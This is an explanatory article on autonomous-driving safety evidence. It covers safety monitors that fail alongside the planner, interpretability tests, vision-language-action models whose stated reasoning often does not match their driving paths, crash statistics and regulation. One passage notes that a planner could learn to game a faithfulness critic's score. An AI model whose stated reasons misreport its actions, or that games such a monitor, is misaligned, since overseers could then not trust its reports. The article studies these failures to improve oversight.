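In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs in the HUGSIM simulator. In 31 of them (17%), a textbook planner completed the route using UniAD's own perception, so UniAD's planner was clearly at fault. Perception was not necessarily at fault in the other 151, because the textbook planner had weaknesses too. It relied on predicted road areas that often left out the turn it needed to take, and on forecasts that missed a car turning towards it.

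These are research planners from 2022 and 2023, and commercial ones may use their detections better. Still, the results support the point that a correct box around an obstacle is weak evidence that the car will brake for it. They are more encouraging about safety programs, since a simple one could have prevented many of these crashes with information the system already had.

A safety program adds little if it fails in the same scenes as the planner. Suppose the planner chooses a dangerous path in one of every 1,000 hazardous scenes, and the safety program misses one dangerous path in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through in one scene in 100,000. But suppose the planner and the safety program share a backbone, and half of the planner's dangerous paths involve a road user that the backbone failed to detect. The safety program then misses all of those, and a dangerous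 path gets through in about one scene in 2,000.

The collision monitor in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reads UniAD's internal features. It failed to predict a crash with a bus because UniAD hadn't detected the bus.

Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but in its 2025 description it doesn't specify whether the layer has any perception of its own. The explicit objects come from the same sensor fusion encoder that serves the planner, and the world decoder that generates paths also produces the signals for validating them. The layer also can't correct every wrong input. In January 2026, for example, a remote assistant wrongly answered that a school bus had no active signals, and a check that accepted this answer would have approved the path.

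### Testing whether the plan depends on an output

To find out whether a planner uses an object, engineers can remove it from the planner's input and see how far the path moves. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, do this with SparseDrive without retraining it. They compare each object's influence with a rough estimate of whether it could physically matter:

influence = change in the path without the object / largest such change in the scene

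relevance = detection confidence × max(overlap with the car's route, urgency) × class weight

suspicion = influence × (1 − relevance)

Urgency rises as the time to a possible collision falls. The full method also raises the suspicion score if an object's influence varies a lot between conditions, such as weather. It never flags a highly relevant object.

Suppose removing the car ahead moves the path by 2 metres, more than any other object, and removing a bin on the verge moves it by 1.6 metres. Dividing each by the largest shift gives an influence of 1 for the car and 0.8 for the bin. If the car's relevance is 0.9 and the bin's is 0.05, the formula gives 0.1 for the car and 0.76 for the bin, so an engineer should look at the bin.

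On nuScenes, relevant road users influenced SparseDrive's path 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones on average, but in some frames the most influential irrelevant object moved the path as much as a relevant one did. Removing such irrelevant objects changed the usual open-loop scores by less than 0.1 metres, so someone checking only those scores would have missed the problem.

The estimate of relevance is a proxy. A van parked at the kerb is outside the car's route and isn't moving, so it gets a low value. A careful driver still slows beside it because a child may be hidden behind it. If engineers made the planner disregard every high-suspicion object, they could remove appropriate caution that it had learned.

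Engineers can also look for information that the system does not output. They train a probe, which is a small classifier, to read a quantity such as another car's future position from the features of a trained network. If the probe succeeds, the features contain that information, but the planner may not use it. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore combines probing with editing. The researchers changed the features that represented another vehicle's movement, either to suggest a possible collision or to correct a mistaken prediction, and checked whether the car's own plan changed. The plan changed in 113 of 181 cases across three planners. The researchers read the plan with a second probe, so the test is more direct evidence of a link between two internal estimates than of a change in driving.

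A sparse autoencoder can make some features easier to interpret. It is a network that turns each set of features into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, where each number ideally stands for one recognisable thing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a team at Purdue University applied this to a simple planner with one camera. Some numbers changed when the team edited a traffic light or stop sign in the image. Raising or lowering individual numbers changed the path's sideways position, its curvature and the braking in a predictable direction. This is good evidence of cause and effect, though only for a small system.

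Such tools can also reveal when a planner relies on correlations that make no causal sense. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) links learned concepts to a planner's predictions and finds that the predictions often depend on such correlations. It still describes the meaning of most concepts, and how they combine in a decision, as an open problem.

### Do a model's stated reasons match its driving?

A vision-language-action model takes in images and produces text and a driving path. The text may read "a pedestrian is entering the crossing, so I will slow down", which is far easier to follow than a list of features. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), Wagner, Taş and colleagues tested ten such models and general-purpose ones on rare situations, such as road closures and accidents. They used a classifier to extract the steering and speed changes described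 in the text and compared these with the path. The path matched all of the stated actions in only 3% to 50% of scenarios, depending on the model.

The team also gave each path a score from 0 to 10 for how it compared with several reference manoeuvres, and removed the reasoning to see what changed. These are the results for the four models built for driving:

| Model | All stated actions match the path | Stated actions score higher when they differ | Path score | Path score without reasoning |
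|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 86% | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| OneVL | 39% | 80% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 46% | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Full agreement is a strict standard because all four steering and speed actions must match. If each action matched 77% of the time, OneVL's average, and the matches were independent, all four would match in only 35% of scenarios. Even so, Alpamayo 2, the best planner of the ten, was one of the least consistent.

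For eight of the ten models, carrying out the stated actions with a simple model of the car's motion gave better paths than the models produced themselves. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models describe sensible actions but fail to turn them into paths. In the two Alpamayo models, the paths were better than the descriptions. An engineer who relied on the text would therefore overrate the planning of the eight models and underrate that of the Alpamayo models. The tests were open-loop, so they don't show how the mismatches would affect a whole trip.

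The mismatch between text and path has several possible causes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that some systems produce the text and path separately from the same visual features. In others, the path could depend on the text, but the network learns it directly from the images because that is easier. OneVL's text comes from an auxiliary decoder, so it has the same weakness as a detection head whose output the planner doesn't use.

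Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested more directly whether the text affects the path. They rewrote a model's reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model produce a new path. To separate meaning from wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They expressed the result as a share of the change from blanking out the cameras.

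For AutoVLA and another model, ORION, changing the meaning of the text had an average effect of about 3%. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an effect of about 16%, so the presence of some text mattered more than its content. Changing the meaning had a larger effect on Alpamayo 1.5, between 14% and 19%. Its stated reasons evidently have some influence, but much less than the images do.

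Manalu and colleagues also compared the stated direction with the side on which the path ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 cases for AutoVLA on one dataset, and in 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, which is about the rate expected by chance. The comparison may understate Alpamayo's consistency because its text often describes small nudges around obstacles. On a road that bends left, a car that nudges right still ends up further left than it started.

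AutoVLA's results show why agreement between a model's text and its path is, alone, weak evidence that the text determines the path. The text usually named the right direction, but rewriting it barely changed the path. The two probably agreed because both reflected the same scene. When the team instead erased an important object from the images, the models stopped mentioning it, but their new paths didn't always match their new reasons.

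Researchers are trying to strengthen the connection between the text and the path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training with a reward that gives equal weight to path accuracy, the format of the text and a learned critic's estimate of how faithful the reasoning is. This could help, though a planner can learn to raise the critic's score without its reasoning becoming more faithful, just as planners learn to exploit a driving score. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to compare text and path while the car drives. This is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene, such as a van to yield to, while the path is a list of coordinates. Such a monitor would also need much more consistent models, because disagreement in half or more of rare scenarios would trigger too many alarms for anyone to act on.

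### What the crash records can and can't settle

Waymo publishes the most detailed record of driverless travel. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas. The rates below are vehicles in crashes per million miles, regardless of fault:

| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
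| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |

Waymo's crash data come from the reports that NHTSA requires. The human figures come from police records for the same areas and exclude motorways. Waymo adjusts these figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

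The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so these figures don't show whether Waymo meets Britain's proposed "careful and competent" standard. The evidence is also weakest for the most serious outcomes. Waymo's serious-injury rate is based on about three crashes, and 271 million miles is close to the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths. The smallest reduction in injury crashes, 48%, was for rear-end collisions. These include cars hitting a Waymo from behind, and the totals don't show whether needless braking contributed.

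Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Against drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re did the comparison with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent either.

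In late 2025 Tesla reported that North American cars using its supervised software drove about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. But like Tesla's total mileage, these figures reflect the software and supervising driver together rather than the software alone, and only on the roads where owners choose to use it.

The record of Tesla's driverless service is still too short to judge its safety. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* reports that the company had driven only 380,000 miles without supervision after a year. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.2 over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have a 29% chance of no injury crashes, so even a record with none would be weak evidence of safety.

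These records don't isolate the effect of intermediate outputs, because Waymo and Tesla also differ in sensors, maps, service areas and human support. Waymo could provide better evidence by publishing how often its validation layer rejects a path and simulating what would have happened if the car had followed it. The simulations would indicate how often the layer prevents crashes, which would justify having it, and how often it raises false alarms.

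### What regulators ask for

Regulators mostly ask for evidence about the vehicle's behaviour and the company's safety process, and don't require a particular intermediate output. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to document their safety concept for an approval authority. It also requires a recorder that logs events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and collisions. Negotiators drafted a broader UN regulation for automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June 2026. The draft would require a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough), audits, tests and monitoring on the road.

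The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles similarly combine documents, audits and tests with reports from vehicles in service. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles under federal law, and NHTSA collects crash reports afterwards. Britain's proposed standard is also based on how a vehicle behaves.

This leaves companies free to choose an architecture, which is sensible while the evidence for any one of them is limited. It also means the required records may not explain a crash. An event log like the one in Regulation No. 157 would show that a car began an emergency manoeuvre, but not whether it had detected the pedestrian. In Tempe, investigators could work out why Uber's software failed because it had stored its changing labels and predicted paths. Regulators could require companies to keep comparable data from any intermediate outputs that the planner or safety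 program uses, without telling them which outputs to build.
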